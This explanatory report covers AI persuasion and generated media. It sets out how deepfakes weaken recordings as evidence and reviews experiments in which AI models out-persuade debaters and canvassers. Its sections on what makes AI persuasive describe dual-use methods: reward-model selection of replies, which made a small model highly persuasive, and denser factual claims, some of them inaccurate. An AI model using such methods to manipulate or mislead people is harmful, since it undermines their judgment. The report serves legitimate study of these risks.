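# AI persuasion and the reliability of text, audio, images and video as evidence

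## How do texts and recordings serve as evidence, and how could AI weaken them?

Most of what people know about events beyond their own surroundings comes from texts, pictures and recordings made by others. These count as evidence because the events they describe or show usually caused them. A newspaper usually reports a flood because a reporter found out about one, and a video shows the flood because light from the water reached a camera. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now produce the same report and video when there was no flood. Some systems argue for almost any position, and in text conversations they do so more persuasively than skilled people. Others make pictures, voices and videos that most people cannot tell from real recordings.

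Generated media means pictures, audio or video made wholly or partly by AI. A deepfake is generated media that falsely shows a real person or event and is realistic enough to pass as a recording. Much generated media does not meet this definition, such as an imaginary landscape in an advertisement, which does not show a real person or event.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses this broad definition and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the listener's reasoning, for example by playing on a known bias. Deception is a form of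 manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot persuades a voter rationally if it gives them the published cost of a tax plan. It manipulates the voter if it warns that their friends will despise them for supporting the plan, and deceives them if it makes up the cost.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a teenager who openly nags for a new phone is not manipulating anyone, though most people would say otherwise. A graphic warning about smoking would be manipulation if any appeal to feeling counted. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues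 (2024) concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because many conversations contain both.

An AI system can mislead using only accurate statements if it selects them one-sidedly. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to software. One definition of deception that El-Sayed and colleagues cite leaves the word out and covers anything that systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of an aim other than truth.

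Experiments rarely separate these kinds of influence. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five turns with an AI model that argued for one side, and then gave their final view. A control group read fixed information cards instead. The persuasive effect is the average shift relative to a control group, usually in percentage points. The researchers called their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", since a participant might have changed their view because of honest reasons, manipulative tactics or both. A large persuasive effect therefore doesn't show whether people had good grounds to change their minds.

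### What the systems do

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write and converse. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Predicting the next piece does not involve checking whether a sentence is true. Accuracy comes from the many true statements in the training text, from developers rewarding correct answers, and from the ability to look things up, which many products give the model. If a user asks, the same model can argue for a claim and then against it.

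Media generators learn from pictures, sounds or videos instead of text. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes the generative adversarial network, the method behind much of the early work. One neural network, the generator, produces samples that imitate a collection of real examples. Another, the discriminator, measures how well the samples match, and the generator improves in response. Most newer image and video generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture appears. Older speech systems joined fragments from a large store of recordings, while current ones learn a voice from samples and produce new speech in it.

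A camera's recording depends on what was in front of the lens, but an AI generator makes a video from its training examples and a request. A generated video of a mayor taking a bribe looks the same whether or not the mayor ever took one, so on its own it isn't evidence either way. This is a problem for viewers because they don't know whether the video they are watching was recorded or generated.

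### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives a measure of how much that uncertainty matters. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The bribe example shows how this works, using invented figures. Before seeing any video, a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the accusation is true, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the mayor did take the money, the chance that a video of it would surface is 0.5. If the mayor did not, only a fake could show it, and when convincing fakes are rare, the chance of one surfacing is 0.001. The ratio of these two chances is 500. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 500 to 99, so the viewer's belief rises to about 83%.

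If fakes become common and the chance of a convincing video of a bribe that never happened rises to 0.05, the ratio drops to 10. The odds then become 10 to 99, and belief that the bribe happened reaches only about 9%.

Out of 10,000 accusations of this kind, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a genuine video. When fakes are rare, about 10 of the 9,900 false accusations come with a fake video, so about five in six videos are genuine. When fakes are common, 495 of the false accusations come with a fake video, and the same 50 genuine videos make up only about one in eleven.

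The damage depends heavily on how likely the viewer thought the accusation was before seeing the recording. If they had thought it as likely as not, a ratio of 10 would still have raised their belief to about 91%. Common fakes therefore do the most damage when a recording has to establish something surprising, which is also when people have relied on recordings most.

The ratio also varies from one video to another, depending on how likely someone is to have faked that particular scene. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that fakes threaten our knowledge that a politician used a slur more than our knowledge that the politician uttered a platitude, although the two videos are equally easy to make. He also notes that the large number of pornographic deepfakes does little to discredit footage of a speech. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, bases his philosophical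 account of the threat on the same comparison of probabilities, and likens fakes to harmless snakes that share the colouring of a venomous species.

### Arguments as evidence

The same method applies to arguments. The evidence is that a reader found an essay convincing, and the likelihood ratio is the chance of the essay convincing the reader if its claim is true, divided by the chance if the claim is false. Suppose a persuader convinces readers eight times in ten when it argues for something true and four times in ten when it argues for something false. The ratio is 2, which is weak evidence. If it succeeds eight times in ten either way, the ratio is 1, and a reader who thought the claim 30% likely before reading should still think so afterwards, however compelling the essay felt.

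An AI system that argues for whatever its operator requests is more like a hired lawyer than a scientist who argues only for what she believes. A juror who admires a defence lawyer's closing speech already knows that the lawyer would have spoken as well for another client. The scientist's choice of side, however, gives information about what she found.

Facts cited in an argument need to be judged separately from the argument itself. Suppose a chatbot argues that a town should close a street to cars and states that injuries fell by a third during a trial closure. The reader can look that up. If it is true, it has a ratio above 1 no matter who mentioned it, because such a fall is more probable if closing the street makes people safer than if it does not. The reader should still discount it somewhat, because a persuader with thousands of studies to draw on can find true and favourable facts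 for many false conclusions. A reader who sees only the chosen facts should ask what a fair sample would have shown. How close AI systems come to a ratio of 1 depends on whether falsehoods are harder to argue for than truths, which experiments can test.

### Two kinds of error

Evidence can fail people by leading them to believe something false or to doubt something true, and Harris traces both failures to fakes. One reader may believe that a celebrity said something they never said. Another, aware that fakes are everywhere, may hesitate to believe anything online, or may decide that sorting the real from the fake isn't worth the effort. Some propagandists seek this second result by putting out incompatible stories so that the audience gives up. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) also describes both dangers, and notes that the loss of trust can spread to authentic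 video.

The bribery example shows why guarding against one error can worsen the other. When fakes are common, there are 50 genuine videos and 495 fakes. A viewer who cannot tell them apart will be wrong about 495 mayors if they believe every video, and will miss 50 corrupt mayors if they believe none. A general warning that videos may be fake pushes viewers towards believing none. This is an improvement when fakes are common, but while they are still rare, it leads people to dismiss videos that are mostly real.

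Chesney and Citron saw this problem in their own advice. They argued that the better the public understands that video can be faked, the more easily a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Reducing both errors together requires a way to tell the videos apart. A test that flags nine in ten fakes, but also one in ten genuine videos, would leave 45 genuine videos and about 50 fakes unflagged. The probability that an unflagged video is real would be nearly a half, up from 9%. That is far better than a blanket warning achieves, but the test would wrongly flag five genuine videos, and passing it would fall well short of proof that a video is real.

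### From retouched negatives to generated video

Photographers have doctored pictures almost since photography began. *First Major Exhibition Devoted to History of Manipulated Photography Before Digital Age*, a 2012 press release from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, announced a show of about 200 examples from the 1840s to the 1990s, including Ernest Eugène Appert's faked scenes of the massacres during the Paris Commune of 1871. The makers exposed a negative more than once, printed several negatives together, or painted over the picture.

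Some of these fakes lasted a long time. *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (Djangi, 2024) describes a portrait from around 1865 that put Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of John C. Calhoun, a pro-slavery politician, and a 1937 photograph of Stalin that Soviet editors republished three years later without Nikolai Yezhov, the secret police chief who had fallen from favour. A picture of General Grant on horseback, assembled from several photographs around 1902, raised no suspicion at the Library of Congress until 2007, when an assistant refiling it thought something looked wrong.

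Such work took skill, and convincing fake video also took a lot of money. That began to change in late 2017, when a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had used software to put celebrities' faces on performers' bodies. The journalist Samantha Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, reported on one with the face of the actor Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018, as Cole recalled in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, Reddit users had built FakeApp, a program that let people without technical training make such videos. A New York Times reporter tried it with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video.

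Chesney and Citron, two American law professors, warned about deepfakes in 2019. They expected the technique to spread quickly because knowledge was the only scarce thing it required, and they imagined a fake of a candidate released on the eve of an election. They also described a real case from 2018, in which someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution. The original showed her tearing up a shooting target. Many people believed the fake, but the professors thought the damage stayed limited because the original was easy to find, journalists were already watching the story, and the fakes were crude. Better generators make fakes less crude but leave the other two protections in place.

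Others doubted that realism was the main danger. Jeffrey Westling argued in Techdirt's *Deception & Trust* (2019) that people decide what to believe largely based on who shared it and what they already think, so a more lifelike fake might add little to older kinds of disinformation.

The tools reached a mass public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Image generators that work from a written description became widely available around the same time. OpenAI's first video generator, Sora, followed in February 2024 but produced no sound. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Google's Veo 3 supported sound by May 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model that produced matching dialogue and sound effects. Users could also put video versions of themselves and their friends into its scenes. OpenAI had withdrawn Sora by 26 April 2026.

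CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported that by October 2026 Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The same report describes a missile strike in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released video as evidence that it was. To weigh that video, a viewer needs to know how likely it was to appear if the missile had not been American, which can't be worked out from an estimate of how much of the internet is fake.

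## Is AI more persuasive than people?

In text conversation, AI systems now shift people's opinions further than experienced debaters and fundraisers do. The evidence comes from randomised experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. As recently as early 2025, similar experiments showed no difference on average between AI and people.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments follow the same plan as the one by Akbulut and colleagues. People rate a statement, such as a proposal for a new tax, from 0 to 100 before and after they meet a persuader, and the researchers compare the change in their ratings with the change in a control group. A computer assigns people to groups at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not think of.

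The control group is necessary because people rate the same statement a little differently the second time, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Spending 15 minutes in a chat window may also affect their answers, so some researchers have the control group chat about an unrelated subject. If average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked to a persuader, and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 15 minus 2, or 13 percentage points.

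An effect of 10 points means that the average answer is 10 points higher than it would have been otherwise. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the participants may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. A 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, since someone who moves from 70 to 80 already agreed. Other researchers count only how many people support the proposal, and on that measure 10 points does mean ten more supporters in every hundred people. The same conversations can produce quite different numbers on the two measures, so it is safer to compare AI with people within one experiment than across experiments.

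### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covers four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

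Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated one of ten positions on British policy, then chatted in writing with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information.

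The first human opponents were ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To find the most talented members, the team also held a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 of them had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The AI next faced competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue for, so everyone competed on issues the debaters expected to argue well. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

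| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour; about £8 extra per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 extra per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
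| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. The debaters moved people almost twice as far as the random laypeople did, so skill clearly helped the humans. The AI's lead was smallest over the debaters, but even that lead has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI also led on all ten issues. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

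The human average could hide a few great persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. None of these estimates exceeded the AI's average. The individual estimates are rough because most of these people held fewer than twenty conversations, but if great persuaders were at all common among debating champions, the estimates should have shown some sign of them.

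The conditions of the contest may have favoured the AI. Its instructions had done well in earlier experiments, whereas the humans competed without knowing how persuasive their own conversations had been. The software also stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written messages out of the human side, but it may have slowed people who would normally prepare answers in advance. In a further experiment, an AI held to human typing speed and message length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's lead therefore applies when its speed and message length are unrestricted, as they normally are when people use chatbots.

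### Donations, and attitudes months later

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider, so in the fourth experiment Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers picked this charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to offer concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in an earlier study of political action.

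Compared with a control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more.

The stakes were low, because the participants were giving away a small bonus from the study. Canvassers also usually work face to face, and they may have been less skilled at persuading people by typing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that success in changing attitudes is uncorrelated with success in changing behaviour, so one can't be used as a measure of the other.

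In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Just over two thirds of those in the attitude experiments (2,782 people) rated the same positions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

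Most of one conversation's effect on an opinion therefore wears off within a year, but a small part remains. Participants in any persuasion experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months, so at least some of the change was probably real.

### Campaign advertisements and elections

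A political campaign is more likely to choose between a chatbot and an advertisement than between a chatbot and a debating champion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. They measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, so their figures are not comparable with the ones above.

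The first experiment, in August 2025, concerned two American policies. One would let immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The other policy would raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The AI argued against this and raised opposition by 13.6 points. The matching video failed to play, so the researchers used the effect it had in one of their earlier experiments. That was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two sets of participants.

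The AI was more persuasive than the video advertisements on both policies, but the formats were very different. The video lasted a minute at most and was the same for everyone, while the AI typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation and replied to what each person typed. A human volunteer with the same seven turns of conversation might also have been more persuasive than the video. The experiment is good evidence that a campaign would gain more from each AI conversation than from each viewing of an advertisement, but weaker evidence about AI's skill as a persuader. Advertisements can also reach people who would never agree to a chat.

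The seven models differed in how persuasive they were. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The uncertainty around these averages is large, but the order was the same on the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise. A Claude model also came first on both policies in August. Newer models were not always much better than the ones they replaced. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 16.7 points, compared with 15.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 3 did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the design changed between the two experiments, which makes this comparison less reliable.

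Developers have since released stronger models, and testing each one on thousands of people is slow and expensive. Automated tests, many of which use a second AI as the listener or judge, are cheaper but do not yet produce consistent results. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine such tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is partly because some models refuse to manipulate, and a refusal scores zero, so a model capable of persuasion can still rank low.

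Elections are a harder test than policies because many voters already have firm views of the candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues reported experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, press release about the study, 2025).

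Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, among more than 2,300 Americans, the AI that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the AI that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), the AI moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points. People who already favoured the AI's candidate moved less. Vargiu and Nai add that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

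The Harris result was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues criticise this comparison because those advertisements were tested in different experiments with different audiences. Their own immigration experiment makes a sounder comparison because it randomly assigned people to the advertisement or the AI.

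### Why earlier studies found no difference

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants found that AI and people were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do (summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*). Research then turned to LLMs. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 participants that messages written by LLMs could shift opinions on policies including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

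In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared LLMs directly with people. Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers divided each difference between AI and people by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' answers vary. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be a difference of 0.6 points.

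The results behind this average varied widely, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation. One of the seven studies, by Schoenegger and colleagues, had already found an AI more persuasive than people with cash incentives. The pooled figure also depends on which studies are included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeat the review, and it found a statistically significant AI lead of 0.14 standard deviations across eight studies. They regard this as close to the original figure, although the original review did not find a lead for AI. Their system wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred, and its review question also allowed comparisons with messages that no human had written. The human reviewers' estimate is therefore the better guide to that period.

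Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Seven of the twelve comparisons in their review used a single written message, and five of the twelve used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. The later experiments put stronger models into live conversations. When the reviewers analysed several features of the studies together, conversation was associated with larger AI effects. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, and it fitted five factors to only twelve results, so it deserves little weight.

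Two experiments from one research group give a clearer answer. Before their 2026 study, Chen, Kalla and Le had worked with others on a very similar one, in which an older Claude model also talked with participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the chatbot was then only as persuasive as traditional campaigning, at an estimated $48 to $75 per voter compared with $100. Because the AI held conversations in both studies, a change of format cannot explain why it later outperformed traditional campaigning. Better instructions cannot explain it either, because in the 2026 study a prompt to argue from information worked no better overall than a plain request to persuade. The most likely cause is that the models themselves improved.

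### Voice, video and other untested settings

The people in these experiments were volunteers, mostly paid, who had agreed to take part in a conversation. Outside an experiment, they could close the window, and they would also hear from the other side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation in a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of covert persuasion in a field experiment had little effect.

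The persuaders in the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Much persuasion happens between friends, or between a doctor and a patient, where trust built over years may matter more than an argument full of facts. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians either. Debaters were a natural choice because they train to win arguments about policy, but a good negotiator may rely on quite different skills.

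Few experiments have tested AI persuaders by voice. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The study compared male-sounding with female-sounding voices, which were equally persuasive overall, and describes no human persuader. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a spoken test with only 24 people. The AI changed their views more than control conversations did, but participants could also read a transcript as they talked, and again there was no comparison with a human speaker.

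There is even less evidence on video. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same kind of material, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional responses. The video was a one-way presentation, not a conversation. It is still not known whether an AI can out-persuade a skilled person who is speaking aloud, on the phone or on camera.

AI's lead may be smaller in speech than in text, but there are reasons to think it would not vanish. In the text contests, the AI's replies to participants averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second. Reading one aloud at an ordinary pace would take about two minutes, and few listeners would sit through several replies that long. But a human face and voice may help less than people assume. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive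 on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgmental listening during video calls did not make the persuader more effective.

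## What makes AI persuasive?

An AI system's persuasiveness might come from the model's size, training that rewards persuasion, the instructions it receives, data about the listener, or the number of facts it delivers. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these. In three experiments with 76,977 British participants, some of whom took part more than once, 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Post-training raised the persuasive effect by up to 51% and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, while model size and personal data mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more factual claims and get more of them wrong.

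### Model size

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasive effect. Larger models often get better post-training too, so the researchers also gave identical conversational training to a set of models that anyone can download. Among these, the gain was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which had their developers' own post-training, it was 0.3 points and indistinguishable from zero.

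Outside estimates put two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o at the same size, but the version from March 2025 had an effect 3.5 points larger than the one from August 2024. That is more than the 3.2-point gain that the trend across all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier study of 200-word political messages, also found that extra size helped less and less.

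### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. One trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, and it had no detectable benefit. The other used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each participant's opinion had changed. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

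Suppose a participant objects that a new railway would cost too much. One draft reply is a commuter's story, another is a comparison with the cost of a new motorway, and a third is a question about what the participant would spend the money on instead. If cost comparisons tended to come before large changes of opinion in the earlier conversations, the reward model scores the second draft highest, without needing a theory of why such replies work.

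This selection added 2.3 points to the downloadable models' average effect of 7.3. It helped make a version of Meta's Llama with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a highly persuasive model without going through a large developer or its safeguards. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

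### Instructions

Each model also received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Some prompts based on psychological research did worse than the basic one, including prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values and to draw out the listener's views before arguing. People may carry out these strategies better than these models did, so the result does not show that the strategies themselves are weak.

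The same information prompt had no overall benefit in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but its effect varied between models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of people who took the AI's side was than in the control group.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
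| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty, but the two GPT models both did much worse with the information prompt. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked, which could explain why the prompt stopped helping, but not why it made these two models do worse. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model the persuasion prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and counted 2.0 factual claims per message, compared with 0.7 in their experiments. However, the study did not compare the models under identical conditions.

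The prompt may have displaced a strategy that worked better. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, for example by phoning their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such calls to action, while the prominence of sources and numbers made no difference. This is weak evidence about causes, because a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative only after the person has started to agree. The ratings also did not count factual claims, and a conversation can contain many of these without citing a source.

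### Personal data

Many people have worried that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) gave early support to this idea. In its experiments, with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones.

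In the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points. They tried giving the AI each participant's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations that included details such as age and political party, and giving the reward model the same details. None of these methods added more than 1 point.

A study of online debates seemed to contradict this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4's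 advantage was 22%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 81% combines the benefit of personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the study is compatible with both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit.

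If the benefit was real, the format may explain why it was larger than in the other experiments. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it could make only a few arguments and it mattered which ones it chose. In a longer conversation, an AI can try many arguments and learn about the listener from the replies.

AI can also persuade people without being good at working out what they know and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. The first target was a simple program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned priorities. The model did very well when it could see those priorities and what the program already knew, but no better than chance when it had to find them out by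 asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and priorities.

### The number of claims

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether or not they are true. In the 2025 experiments, prompts that raised claim density also tended to raise persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The information prompt led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

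Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the conditions, leaving much of it to other causes. For example, the reward model raised the downloadable models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those extra claims would add only about a third of a point. The reward model was probably also selecting better claims, or better ways to present them.

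Prompts and reward models change many features of a conversation at once. The second experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study tested the role of quantity more directly, by helping the human persuaders and restricting the AI. The researchers invited back 43 of the elite debaters who had lost to the AI. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against it, read its instructions, and reviewed their old conversations with a record of how much each had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

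After this coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, to 9.7, a change that could easily be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers also made the AI write at a debater's pace. Its replies averaged 55 words, about a fifth of their usual length, and took about a minute and a half to appear. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

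Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89) and was a better predictor than word count. The researchers measured claim density on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Confident wording does not explain AI's lead, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

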